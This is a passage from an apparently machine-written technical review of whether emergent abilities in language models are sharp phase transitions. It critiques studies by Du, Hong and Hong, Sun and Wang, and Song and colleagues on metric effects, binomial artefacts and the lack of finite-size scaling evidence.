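This is evidence that all-or-nothing scoring is not the full explanation, but a bend in a curve can still be smooth. Suppose accuracy is 16 percentage points above guessing at a loss of 2.0, and this margin halves with each 0.05 increase in loss. The margin would be 4 points at a loss of 2.1, 1 point at 2.2 and half a point at 2.25. If separate measurements vary by about a point, the curve will appear to leave the guessing level near 2.2, although it has no kink.

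Results for all three model sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so the bend did not visibly sharpen as the models grew. Either the bend was already too sharp to resolve or it has a fixed, smooth shape, and comparing the sizes doesn't show which. Du and colleagues define an emergent ability with a formula that is zero above a threshold loss and positive below it. The formula assumes that the ability starts at a definite loss, which the data would have to establish.

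Another family of models could also have a threshold other than 2.2 for the same ability. Du and colleagues note that pretraining loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

### A transition in a small language model?

Hong and Hong (2025) report a transition in a model with 3.6 million weights that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time (*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*). They trained it five times and examined the words it produced. Several word statistics changed together between about steps 230 and 250. Around the same time, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell.

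The training and validation losses showed no such change. Hong and Hong see this as a reason to use more sensitive measures, but it also means they have not found a transition in the loss. They describe their statistics as continuous and therefore safe from metric effects. However, the statistics are based on an all-or-nothing rule like exact match, because they count a word as correct only if the whole word appears in the original text.

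Part of the reported reorganization also follows from how the paper counts correct words. It divides the text into windows of 21 words and calculates the variance of the number of correct words per window, divided by the mean. It uses a ratio of 1 as the standard for random, independent events. The ratio for correct words starts near 1 and then falls, while the same ratio for incorrect words starts below 1 and rises toward it.

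A model whose words are correct independently, with a smoothly rising probability q, would do the same. If every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, the number of correct words follows a binomial distribution, and the ratios are

correct words: 1 − q

incorrect words: q

When q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The two types of words appear to swap roles, although nothing has jumped. This calculation does not explain the brief disturbance around step 240, which may be a real change in how the model writes.

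Hong and Hong show a fairly rapid change in the model's output, but they tested only one model size. They leave finite-size scaling, which would test whether the change sharpens in larger systems, to future work. Their evidence therefore doesn't meet the standard that Bi and colleagues set for modular addition.

### Large language models

A limited search found no 2026 study that measures the task loss of large language models over many runs and tests whether a sudden change sharpens as the system grows. The BERT experiment on attention heads used only one model size, and the data-mixing experiments used model size as a control parameter.

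Comparisons of many existing models can't easily fill this gap. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang, in a 2025 analysis of two public leaderboards with 1,186 and 4,569 models, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But Sun and Wang fitted smooth curves to models trained in different ways, and pooling such models can hide jumps that occur at different model sizes.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion using data from 63 language models. It describes a critical model size at which the relationship between abilities changes. It reports a Bayes factor of 72.9, meaning that the data are 72.9 times more probable under a description with two regimes than under one with a single regime. A smooth crossover can also have two regimes, so this result does not establish a sharp transition.

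*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes the standard finite-size scaling formula as a hypothesis for language models with about 1 to 30 billion weights. The models come from several families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so differences in architecture and training data could easily be mistaken for effects of size.

The closest recent study, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines the geometry of a model's internal activity by tracking how the representation of a document changes from layer to layer. It measures how distinct the document is from others and how many directions its tokens vary in. These two quantities settled in the same small region in eight trained models from five families, but drifted away from it in most of 156 untrained networks.

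Song and colleagues interpret Pythia-1.4B's change from drifting to settling during training as a phase transition. They draw the boundary from the regions that trained and untrained networks occupy. These regions overlap, but Song and colleagues expect the overlap to narrow in deeper networks. This resembles a finite-size prediction, but it concerns the number of layers and the shape of internal representations. A sharp boundary would not by itself mean that the loss on any task jumps.
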